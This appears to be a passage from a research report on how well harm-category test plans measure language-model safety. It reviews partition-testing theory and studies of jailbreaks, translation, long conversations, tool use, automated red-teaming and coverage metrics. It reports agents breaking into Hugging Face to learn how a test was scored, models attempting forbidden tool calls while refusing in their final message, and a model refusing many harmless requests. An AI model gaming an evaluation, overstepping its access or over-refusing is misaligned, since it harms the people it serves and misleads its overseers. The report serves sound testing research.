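| 100 tests per category, drawn at random from all its combinations | 1,200 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Five tests in each combination | 1,200 | 100% | 99.998% |

The third plan uses the same taxonomy as the sweep, with the same number of tests in each category, and works almost perfectly. The sweep is therefore weak because it draws every test from one small part of each category, not because it uses the taxonomy. But all four plans cover 100% of categories, so a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell which plan the developer used.

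Spreading the tests evenly also makes some failures harder to find. If the model fails on 1% of plain requests in only one category, the sweep's 100 prompts in that category have a 63% chance of finding a failure, while the even spread's five have a 5% chance. And if the model failed 1% of the time in the six bad combinations, instead of 30%, the even spread would have only about a one in four chance of finding a failure. The even spread can find failures outside plain requests, but five tests are too few to show that a combination is safe.

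The grid is an assumption, since choosing different contexts and routes would give a different number of combinations. There is some evidence that small grids are useful for ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) reported that combinations of relatively few conditions had caused the failures they studied in a variety of domains. They added that testing all such combinations is as good as exhaustive testing only if each condition has few possible values and the software does not depend on complex sequences of events. Prompts and long conversations meet neither requirement, so a single combination in the grid may include very different cases.

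### What the defence of partition testing establishes

One response to Hamlet and Taylor is that a tester can avoid the cases where partition testing does worse than random testing by giving each class a number of tests proportional to its size. Chen, Tse and Yu report proofs that this proportional sampling is never less likely than random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are, and that no other way of allocating the tests guarantees this for every program.

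Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional sampling may require an enormous number of tests to get the proportions exact, and that it makes partition testing imitate a weaker method. Chen, Tse and Yu reply that approximate proportions will do, and that proportional sampling still puts a test in every class, including small ones that random tests might never hit. The chance of finding a failure is then at least as high as the failure rate of the worst class. They do not claim that proportional sampling is always best, and a tester who knows something about where failures are likely may do better by concentrating on those places.

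Running five tests in each of 240 equally large combinations is proportional sampling, whereas the category sweep runs no tests in 228 of them. Even between categories, equal numbers of tests are proportional only if the categories are equally large, and "nonviolent crimes" probably covers many more situations than "defamation", though nobody has a good way to count either. Disproportionate sampling can also be justified. Chen, Tse and Yu cite earlier work in which the best number of tests for a class depended on how serious its failures were as well as on how often inputs fell into it, which would justify extra tests on weapons.

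In a second reply, *Partition testing vs. random testing*, Gutjahr (1999) objected that earlier comparisons had treated the failure rate of each class as known, although testers don't know those rates beforehand. Gutjahr treated them as uncertain and found that assuming they were known had systematically favoured random testing. If the rates are independent and equal on average, partition testing is never worse than random testing and can be up to k times as likely to find a failure, where k is the number of classes.

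Suppose inputs fall into 12 classes, one of which contains nearly all of them. For each class, independently, there is a 1% chance that the model fails on every input; otherwise it fails on none. Twelve random tests will nearly all land in the large class, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. Running one test in each class finds a failure 11% of the time, because it checks all 12 classes.

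This is a good argument for testing every category rather than, for example, sampling ordinary conversations. Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons or self-harm, so a sample could easily miss a category the developer had neglected. But the argument applies equally to contexts and routes. A tester who is unsure how often a model fails in long conversations or on planted text has reason to test those too.

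The third defence came partly from Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, argued that some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect, and used methods from the design of experiments to create better partitions. Chen, Tse and Yu describe a measure from this work that makes different test plans comparable. It is the failure rate, ρ, at which random testing with the same number of tests would be just as likely to find a failure:

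ρ = 1 − [(1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ]^(1/n)

In the example with 240 combinations, the true failure rate θ is 0.75%, because six combinations fail 30% of the time. For the even spread of 1,200 tests, ρ is 0.89%, so the plan is as effective as random testing would be on a model that fails slightly more often. For the category sweep, ρ is 0.

When a set of tests finds no failures, a statistician can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but Nair and colleagues' analysis shows that this limit applies to ρ. With proportional sampling, ρ is at least as large as θ, so an upper limit on ρ is also an upper limit on θ. With the sweep, a developer could correctly show that ρ is very small and still learn nothing about the 0.75%.

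In *Stochastic orders in partition and random testing of software*, Boland, Singh and Cukic (2002) later established conditions under which partition testing tends to find more faults than random testing, as well as being more likely to find at least one. All these defences concern how well partition testing finds failures in the classes it samples, so they support no conclusion about a class that received no tests.

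Hamlet and Taylor themselves call partition testing an essential part of software development. Classes based on the specification are particularly good at revealing missing logic, where a programmer forgot to handle a case. The equivalent for a language model would be missing training, such as a model that was never trained to avoid defamation. Such a model might fail on most defamatory requests. A sweep is well suited to finding a gap that large, because a handful of plain prompts would expose it.

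They also regard partition testing as the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to appear in ordinary use. Suppose the six bad combinations together account for one request in 10,000. A sample of 1,200 ordinary requests would then have about a 3.5% chance of finding a failure, while five tests in each combination would almost certainly find one.

Hamlet and Taylor observe that once programmers have corrected the faults a set of tests exposed, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance. If a developer tests a model in every harm category, trains it on the prompts it failed and then repeats the same tests, the model will probably pass, but the developer will learn very little about the rest of each category.

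## How failure rates change when the harm category stays the same

Researchers can test whether a harm category is homogeneous by keeping the harmful requests the same and changing something else, such as the language. If the category were homogeneous, the results would stay the same. Several groups have run such experiments, though some changed more than one thing at once.

### Disguised requests

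In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, a draft of the one Maple and colleagues later released. They ran 1,200 plain prompts from AILuminate's practice set, covering all 12 hazards, on 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They then applied each of several known jailbreak tactics to every prompt and tested the altered prompts on the same models, with the same judge. The average share of acceptable responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. According to MLCommons, every model scored lower under attack than on the plain prompts.

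The share of acceptable responses fell in every category:

| Hazard | Plain requests (%) | Under attack (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 89 | 63 | 26 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| Defamation | 82 | 59 | 23 |
| Nonviolent crimes | 82 | 60 | 22 |
| Intellectual property | 88 | 66 | 22 |
| Privacy | 85 | 64 | 21 |
| Specialised advice | 85 | 65 | 20 |
| Sex-related crimes | 82 | 62 | 20 |
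| Violent crimes | 75 | 56 | 19 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 77 | 59 | 18 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 74 | 59 | 15 |
| Sexual content | 59 | 53 | 6 |

Apart from sexual content, all categories scored within 15 points of each other in each round, and disguising the requests lowered each of their scores by at least 15 points. Disguising a request therefore made at least as much difference as changing the kind of harm. The score for specialised advice, which the later version of the benchmark leaves out, fell by about the average amount.

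The weakest tactic had almost no effect overall, but each of the others lowered at least one model's score by more than 30 points. For every tactic but one, at least one model scored higher under attack than at baseline. In a smaller trial with five models that accept images, one tactic worked every time against one model and never against another. A category's attack success rate therefore depends heavily on which tactics the tester included.

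The size of the fall is uncertain because the judge made many mistakes. Goel and colleagues checked it against a labelled set of 921 items, which they had put through the same attack tactics. It passed 17.1% of the violating responses and flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors:

expected measured rate = (share of violations the judge catches × true rate) + (share of acceptable responses it flags × (1 − true rate))

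The judge flagged 39.93% of responses under attack. On the labelled set, it wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses. If its error rates were the same under attack, the true failure rate there would be only about 19%. Its error rates must have been different at baseline, because it flagged only 20.11% of all responses there, and a judge with the labelled-set error rates would have flagged at least 29.7%. The judge therefore probably flagged a larger share of acceptable responses under attack than at baseline, which would account for some of the 20-point gap and, in the worst case, nearly all of it. The problem would be smaller if the labelled set contained unusually hard cases, which it may have. Goel and colleagues consider the judge too inaccurate for a full release.

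The contrast was much sharper in a later test of four leading closed models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, using publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological threats. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

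The last two results are the best evidence that disguising a request does not always make much difference. If a model refuses weapons requests both when they are stated plainly and when they are disguised in all the usual ways, a plain test is a fair guide to how it handles the disguised ones. But FAR.AI's threshold was high enough to exclude an attack that worked on half the requests in a domain, so a score of zero does not mean that every attempt failed.

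### Other languages

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) took 200 harmful English requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and produced versions of them in 60 languages. They did the same in 44 languages with 500 requests from another public set, WildGuardMix. The table shows how often six open models gave an answer that another language model judged unsafe.

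| Model | HarmBench, English (%) | HarmBench, translated (%) | WildGuardMix, English (%) | WildGuardMix, translated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Testing in English missed a serious weakness in Olmo, which gave no unsafe answers to 200 English requests but answered more than one in eight of the translated ones. Llama did worse in English, and Gemma did worse in English on one set and better on the other, so an English result does not show whether a model will do better or worse on translated requests.

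The failure rates of Qwen and GPT-OSS hardly changed between languages, so testing them in English would have given a good estimate of their rates in the other languages. However, GPT-OSS also refused between 32% and 45% of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones.

The translated requests differed from the originals in wording as well as language. To make them, the researchers removed the harmful phrases from each request to leave a template, then filled the gaps with other phrases of the same type. They also paraphrased some templates. Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed that 91% of a sample of the harmful requests were harmful.

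On WildGuardMix, between 60% and 100% of a model's unsafe answers came from templates that it answered safely with some fillings and unsafely with others. Testing only one filling per template would have missed about half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer. A model can therefore answer one request safely and another unsafely when the two differ by only a phrase or two, which weakens the argument that a trained model treats similar requests alike.

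Neuwinger and colleagues also tried fillings that named local groups, institutions and events. When they kept the rest of the wording fixed, local and generic fillings produced unsafe answers about equally often. But of the harmful behaviours that the model assisted with under either kind of filling, it assisted with fewer than half under both. Two test sets can therefore give the same failure rate for a category and still find mostly different failures.

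### Longer conversations

The evidence on conversation length is harder to interpret. Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models in *Proprietary Problems*, a study from Cisco, which sells AI security products. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and several hundred multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% for single prompts to 24.68% for multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% on Gemini 3 Pro. It fell for three models in Amazon's Nova family, with Nova Lite's rate dropping 34.74 percentage points.

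Conversation length may not explain all of these differences. Conley and Chang sort the single prompts by type of content, such as profanity and specialised advice, but sort the multi-turn attacks by categories such as murder and bomb threats, so the two sets may not cover the same harms. Many of the multi-turn categories also had only about five attacks per model, which is too few to compare individual categories.

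An attacker who can adapt over several turns also gets more than one try. Five independent tries at Claude Opus 4.5's single-prompt rate of 2.19% would succeed at least once 10.5% of the time, close to the 11.16% that Conley and Chang measured for multi-turn attacks. Matching GPT-5.4's increase would take about ten tries.

The study also contains a cleaner comparison between two settings of the same model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which can answer directly or reason first. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time when it answered directly and 43.47% when it reasoned first. For single prompts, the rates were 34.15% and 23.98%. A customer who switches off reasoning may therefore be using a much less safe model than the one the developer tested.

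OpenAI has acknowledged that long conversations can weaken safeguards even when no one is attacking the model. In *Helping people when they need it most*, an August 2025 post, the company said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI published no failure rates, but it can see far more long conversations than outside researchers, and it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. A single-turn sweep therefore tests the self-harm category only in the short exchanges where OpenAI expects its safeguards to work best.

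### Tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared chat with tool use. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each to five open models in three forms: a chat message, an instruction to a model with tools, and a more forceful instruction with the same tools. The tools could, for example, place a trade or change a student's grade. A program checked the models' tool calls against 20 forbidden actions.

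In chat, Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of the harmful requests. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on 51.9% of the requests it had refused in chat (about 150 of 289). The equivalent rate was 28.7% for Mistral-7B, 22.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, 13.2% for Gemma-3-27B and 9.8% for Command R 7B. Command R's rate was low partly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

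The forceful instruction raised Qwen's rate to 65.7% but slightly lowered Gemma's. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, lowered the rate for all five models. Gemma's fell from 25% with neutral instructions to 3%, while Qwen's fell only from 63% to 39%.

The chat requests did not mention tools, while the other versions named specific ones, so the wording changed along with the setting. The program also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of runs with harmless requests, far too few to explain Qwen's result. The models are small by current standards, which is a more serious limitation.

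*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 17,420 simulated runs. Every model had runs in which it attempted a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final message. A judge who read only the final message would have scored these runs as passes. In a third of all runs, the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, but the model still attempted a forbidden call and then refused in 219 of them. The study did not compare chat with tool use.

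Changing the system prompt also greatly affected the share of runs without a forbidden call. The gap between the best and worst wording was 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal information, but the models attempted the calls just as often. A blocked call would pass a test of the whole product but fail a test of the model alone.

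Agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. AILuminate lists this kind of cyber harm under nonviolent crimes, but in this case it did not come from a user's request.

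### Proposed mechanisms

*Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, gives the best-known explanation for these differences and proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and an attacker can write a request that sets these two aims against each other. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may be able to answer a request written in a form that it never learned to refuse.

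Goel and colleagues' account of jailbreaks fits the first cause. They write that most attacks that wrap a request in a template exploit the model's ability to follow instructions.

The language results fit mismatched generalisation better, and Neuwinger and colleagues found some direct support for it. They gave Olmo-3-7B extra training on refusals and harmless answers in many languages, and its rate of unsafe answers to the multilingual HarmBench requests fell from 21.5% to 4.3%. Across the models they trained, the improvement was almost as large in languages missing from the extra training, so safety training can generalise beyond its examples. But the extra training also raised Olmo's refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 2.7% to 28.4%. Mismatched generalisation also does not explain why Llama-3.3-70B did worst in English, the language in which developers do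 most of their safety training.

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity. This direction is roughly a signal that is stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Suppressing it made models refuse less, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether this signal explains the difference between chat and tool use. It was weaker in four of their five models when tools were available. It also helped to predict unsafe calls. In randomly chosen pairs of one unsafe run and one safe run, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

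Restoring the signal to its level in chat eliminated between 13% and 90% of the unsafe tool calls, and less than half in most models. Most of these calls disappeared because the model stopped using tools, not because it made a safer call. Suppressing the signal also made two of the models refuse harmful chat requests more often, the opposite of what Arditi and colleagues' account predicts. The weakened signal is therefore at most part of the explanation for the unsafe calls, and its role differs from model to model.

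None of these mechanisms is specific to one kind of harm, which may be why MLCommons's results fell by such similar amounts in most categories.

### Ranking models by their plain scores

Even if failure rates change under attack, a buyer could still use a plain test to choose between models, as long as the better model stays better. The MLCommons results give some support for this. Of the 39 models, 29 dropped by exactly one of the benchmark's five grades under attack, so their order by grade stayed the same. Another six dropped by two grades, and four kept their grade. But the grades are broad, so the order of two models with the same grade may have reversed.

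The difference between two models can also change with the language of the requests or with access to tools. On the English HarmBench requests, Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers 0% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 13.0%. On the translated requests, the order reversed, with Olmo at 13.7% and Llama at 5.3%. Gupta and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat, but with tools Qwen made an unsafe call on 54.4% of all the harmful requests and Llama on 28.9%.

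In Conley and Chang's study of 15 models, Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest attack success rate on single prompts but the lowest in multi-turn attacks. The five Claude models did comparatively well in both. A score on plain prompts can therefore be a useful first filter, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model that will work in another language or use tools.

### Which attack success rates can be compared

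Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published attack success rates often can't support the comparisons people make. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. One study they discuss reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 tries at each request and succeeded if the best response counted as harmful, while the older one was scored on a single response. An attack that works on only 1% of tries has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392.

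Chouldechova and colleagues took plain requests from another study and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B to show the effect of repeated sampling alone. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. The earlier study's best jailbreak had scored 88%, though with a different judge. Some of that study's requests were also not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities.

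The choice of judge can change which of two models appears more vulnerable. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated judges from these papers on the same responses from two Llama models. With one judge, the success rate of one attack was 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. With another, it was 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. A human annotator found little difference between the models.

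Larger differences depended less on the choice of judge. The researchers also tested a second method, which altered the models' internals, and all eight judges found it more successful than the first by at least 58 points. A difference of two or three points between models may therefore disappear with another judge, but one as large as the gap between Qwen3-14B's behaviour in chat and with tools is unlikely to.

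The comparisons by route, language and tools are better controlled than most, because each study started from the same harmful requests and scored every model the same way. But the rates can't be compared across studies to show whether tools or language matter more. Olmo's 13.7% is the share of translated requests that it answered unsafely, while Qwen3-14B's 51.9% is the rate of forbidden tool calls among only the requests that it had refused in chat.

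## Whether finer categories and added attack dimensions close the gap

If failure rates change with language, disguise and tools, a developer can test those too, divide the harm categories more finely, or measure which parts of the model the tests exercise. Each of these can improve on testing only plain English requests, but each still requires someone to list what to cover. How much the list helps depends on whether it separates the situations in which the model passes from those in which it fails.

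### Finer harm categories

A longer list of harms guards against neglect. A tester who must write prompts for fraud cannot fill "nonviolent crimes" with questions about arson.

But splitting a category by outcome separates passes from failures only if the outcomes have different failure rates. If a model fails in a share p of the situations in a category, p(1 − p) measures how mixed the category is. It is 0 if all the situations pass or all fail, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half fail. Now divide the category into k pieces, where piece i contains a share wᵢ of the situations and fails at rate pᵢ:

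average mixture after the split = p(1 − p) − [w₁(p₁ − p)² + … + wₖ(pₖ − p)²]

The term in square brackets measures how much the pieces' failure rates differ. If they all fail at the same rate, the split achieves nothing, even with a thousand pieces.

An email assistant might refuse every plain request but obey planted instructions 30% of the time. If half the situations in each category involve planted text, the assistant fails 15% of the time in each category, and the mixture for nonviolent crimes is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. Splitting that category into fraud, money laundering, arson and hacking leaves the mixture at 0.1275, because the assistant also fails 15% of the time in each of those. Splitting it into plain requests and planted text lowers the mixture to 0.105.

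The MLCommons results that Goel and colleagues reported allow a rough check on real models. If the 12 hazards are weighted equally, and plain and disguised prompts are too, the overall failure rate is 30% and the mixture is 0.210. Splitting by hazard lowers the mixture to 0.207, while splitting into plain and disguised prompts lowers it to 0.200. Splitting by both creates 24 pieces and lowers it to 0.197. Disguise therefore separates passes from failures about three times as well as hazard does, but neither separates them well. Some of the remaining mixture comes from differences between the 39 models and from the judge's mistakes.

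Finer categories also leave fewer tests for each category. With 1,200 prompts, each of AIR 2024's 314 categories would get fewer than four. If the model failed on 10% of the prompts in one category, four tests would have only a 34% chance of finding a failure.

Labels also become less reliable as categories get finer. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a study from the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorted published attacks on language models into 507 types. Two experts who separately labelled the same 115 attacks chose the same type 70.4% of the time, and the same cell in a coarser 24-cell grid 86.1% of the time. Some of the 507 types were still broad, with 60 containing at least ten distinct techniques each and the largest containing 126. The study classified attacks rather than harms, but a long harm taxonomy is likely to have similar problems.

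### Grids filled by automated search

A developer can keep the harm categories and cross them with attack styles. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a well-known way of filling such a grid automatically. It uses a quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for a good solution of every type instead of a single best one. The tester sets up a table, called an archive, with harm categories along one side and attack styles, such as role play or slang, along the other. Each cell has room for one prompt. The search then repeats these steps:

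1. The program picks a prompt from the archive and a cell to aim for, favouring cells where attacks have worked badly so far.
2. A language model, called the mutator, rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's category and style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if it is too similar to the old one.
4. The model under test answers the new prompt.
5. Another language model, the judge, compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The program keeps the prompt with the more harmful answer. If the cell was empty, the new prompt takes it.

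Samvelyan and colleagues reported attack success rates above 90% for every model they tested. Such a search works well for demonstrating failures, because a single working prompt proves that its cell contains at least one failure.

However, a filled cell does not always mean the model failed, because it holds the best prompt found so far, which the model may have refused. If so, the cell shows that the search's attempts failed, which is stronger evidence that the model resists such prompts after 1,000 attempts than after two. A cell with a working prompt gives no failure rate, because the search kept only its best attempt. An empty cell means only that the search never produced a prompt for it.

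Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers and the search makes 50 attempts at a cell, the chance of at least one false success is 92%, assuming the errors are independent. The search would then keep that prompt as one of its best, so a person should check the filled cells before anyone counts them as failures.

Later versions improve the search. Ruby Teaming gives the mutator a memory of earlier attempts, Ferret writes several candidates at each step and picks among them with a scoring model, and RainbowPlus keeps more than one prompt per cell. These methods may fill the grid faster or with better attacks, but someone still has to supply its rows and columns. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent that likewise reports success rates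 for the combinations of harm and attack that the tester chose.

Both Rainbow Teaming and the Tencent tool use language models to write attacks and to judge the answers. If those models were trained on similar text, they may miss the same failures. For example, a mutator trained on little text about South Korean society will write few prompts that draw out insults about the country's provincial universities. A judge with the same gap in its training may not flag such an insult. The cell would then look safe even though the tested model fails there.

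Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two judges each miss 10% of harmful answers independently, only 1% of harmful answers will get past both. If they miss the same answers, the full 10% will still get through, and the judges' agreement will seem to confirm that those answers are harmless.

Iyer and colleagues faced this problem when they used one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both to find attacks in research papers and to classify them. They acknowledge that a systematic blind spot "would be invisible." An expert who read 13 of the papers found that Gemini had missed 9 of their 85 attacks, all lesser-known. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 reclassify 200 attacks, but Gemini had already found all 200, so this check could not reveal attacks Gemini had missed.

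Testers can sometimes do without a judge. To check whether an agent leaks data, for instance, they can plant an unusual string of characters in the data and search the agent's output for it. This method can't detect bad medical advice.

### Covering pairs and triples

A grid grows quickly as testers add dimensions. Combinatorial testing, a method from ordinary software, keeps the number of tests down by covering every small combination of settings without running every full combination. Each dimension is a factor, such as language, and each entry in it is a value, such as French. The measure is called t-way coverage, where t is the number of factors in each small combination:

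t-way coverage = (combinations of values for t factors that appear in at least one test) ÷ (all such combinations)

With t at 2, full coverage means that every pair of values from different factors appears together in at least one test.

The case for this method rests on data like those Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo published in 2004. They examined reports of software failures and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one. In a web browser, 29% of the failures needed only one condition, 76% needed two or fewer, and 95% needed three or fewer. The figures for a web server were 42%, 70% and 89%. None of the failures they studied needed more than six.

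Testing all pairs would therefore have caught most of these failures, and testing all triples would have caught nearly all of them. But failures are reported only if somebody notices them, and failures that need many conditions are harder to notice, so the data may make failures look simpler than they are.

The earlier example had 12 harm categories, five routes and four contexts, which gives 240 triples. Covering all pairs takes at least 60 tests, because there are 12 × 5 = 60 pairs of category and route, and each test can include only one.

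Sixty tests are also enough to cover every pair at least once. We can number the categories from 0 to 11, the routes from 0 to 4 and the contexts from 0 to 3, then write one test for each pair of category and route. The context for each test is the remainder when the sum of its category and route numbers is divided by 4. Each category then appears with all four contexts across its five routes, and each route appears with each context three times across the 12 categories.

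Suppose the model tends to fail when it has tools and reads planted text, whatever the kind of harm. Three of the 60 tests combine those two conditions. If the model fails every time, all three will expose the problem. If it fails 30% of the time, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them will. Running the whole set three times, for 180 tests, raises that chance to 96%. Language models need repeated tests because they are less predictable than ordinary software, for which one test of each pair is often enough.

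A failure that also depends on the kind of harm is easier to miss. It may occur only with one particular category, route and context, and the 60 tests include only a quarter of the 240 such triples.

Combinatorial testing is most useful when there are many dimensions. Adding ten versions of the system prompt would raise the number of full combinations from 240 to 2,400, but the minimum number of tests that cover all pairs would rise only from 60 to 120. Testers can therefore include a dimension that might matter with far fewer extra tests. However, they can't include a dimension that nobody has listed, and a single value, such as "a long conversation", still covers many different cases.

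### Coverage of the model's internal states

Some researchers have tried to avoid lists of inputs by measuring what happens inside the model, much as engineers measure which lines of a program their tests run. The simplest measure is neuron coverage. A neuron here is one of the model's internal units, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input:

neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold) ÷ (all neurons measured)

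In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this and four related measures on four open models. They ruled out several others as impractical for large models, some because computing them requires the model's activations on all its training data. Storing the internal states for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes.

Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary queries, then added 500 more of various kinds. In the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, paraphrases of queries already in the set raised neuron coverage by an average of 3.16%, while jailbreaks raised it by 15.23%. This suggests that the measure can distinguish new behaviour from repetition. But jailbreaks raised coverage even more, by 24.07%, in Pythia-12B, which has no safety training to overcome. Zhou and colleagues suggest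 that the unusual wording of jailbreaks may explain such increases. They did not try adding 500 new ordinary queries, which would have shown how much coverage rises simply because the text is new.

A later study found that harmless text can greatly raise some of the related measures. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose an alternative that measures only the internal activity most relevant to safety. RACC stands for Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, and it works as follows:

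1. The tester runs 100 harmful prompts through the model and records its activations in several middle layers. These are the calibration prompts.
2. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the 64 directions along which the activations vary most. Wei and colleagues treat each direction as a safety concept, such as violence or deception.
3. For each test prompt x, the tester calculates how far its activations lie along each direction j:

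   fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for the prompt, μ is their average over the calibration prompts, and vⱼ is the direction.
4. The tester measures how much of this space the tests have reached. The simplest of RACC's six measures is the share of directions on which at least one test scores above a threshold. Another applies the idea of pairwise testing by counting the pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together.

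Wei and colleagues compared RACC with the five neuron-based measures on three models of about 7 billion parameters. They started with direct harmful requests from either SorryBench or ORBench-Toxic, both public test sets, and then added other prompts. The table shows the average percentage rise in each group of measures.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
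|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.82 | 8.75 | 11.02 | 7.90 |
| Paraphrases | 1.74 | 7.77 | 6.74 | 21.65 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76 | 21.56 | 2.68 | 43.26 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67 | 9.60 | 17.89 | 12.89 |

A developer could therefore raise the average neuron-based score more by adding harmless questions than by adding working jailbreaks. Neuron coverage, one of the five measures in that average, rose by less than 1% when harmless questions were added, because the harmful requests had already activated nearly all the neurons. Harmless questions raise RACC only slightly, which is an improvement. Jailbreaks raise it more than other new harmful requests do, but the difference is small on SorryBench and larger on ORBench.

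RACC can also help testers decide which prompts to run first. Wei and colleagues tested this on a pool in which 70% of the attacks had failed. After selecting half of the batches, RACC had picked an average of 110 to 115 successful attacks, depending on which of its measures was used, compared with 89 for the neuron-based measures.

But RACC still depends on the harm taxonomy. Wei and colleagues sampled the calibration prompts evenly across the harm categories of each test set, so the 64 directions reflect differences among requests in those categories. When they calibrated RACC on only two of ORBench's ten categories, test sets drawn from two other categories scored 25.10% lower than test sets drawn from the calibration categories. This is evidence, as they argue, that RACC measures the intended concepts, but it also means that a developer who tests for a harm missing from the calibration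 prompts may get a lower coverage score for doing so.

A full score does not guarantee that the tests included jailbreaks. For Qwen-2.5-7B, direct requests alone covered practically 100% of the pairs of directions, so adding jailbreaks could hardly raise that figure. Coverage also depends on the threshold. For Vicuna-7B, the same direct requests covered 72% of the directions at a threshold of 3, 52% at 5 and 20% at 8. In a case study, the prompt that covered the most pairs was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

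Wei and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. RACC requires access to a model's internal activations, so an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a closed model could not use it.

### Checking the denominator of an attack grid

Iyer and colleagues examined how much of the range of known attacks public benchmarks cover. They took 507 attack types from 932 papers published between 2023 and 2026 and arranged them in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's goals: getting harmful text from the model, hijacking its tools, extracting private information, and disrupting the service. The six columns are techniques, including persuasion, disguise, planted text and interference with the model's internals.

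They then placed three benchmarks on the grid. HarmBench covers four cells, all about getting a model to produce harmful text, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two, which involve planted text. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. Three more benchmarks added no new cells. This is useful evidence that public tests cluster in a few areas, but the percentage depends heavily on what one counts.

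| What counts | Covered | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| All cells, ignoring those a benchmark covers only in part | 4 | 24 | 17% |
| Cells that contain at least one attack type | 5 | 19 | 26% |
| Attack types in covered cells | 409 | 507 | 81% |

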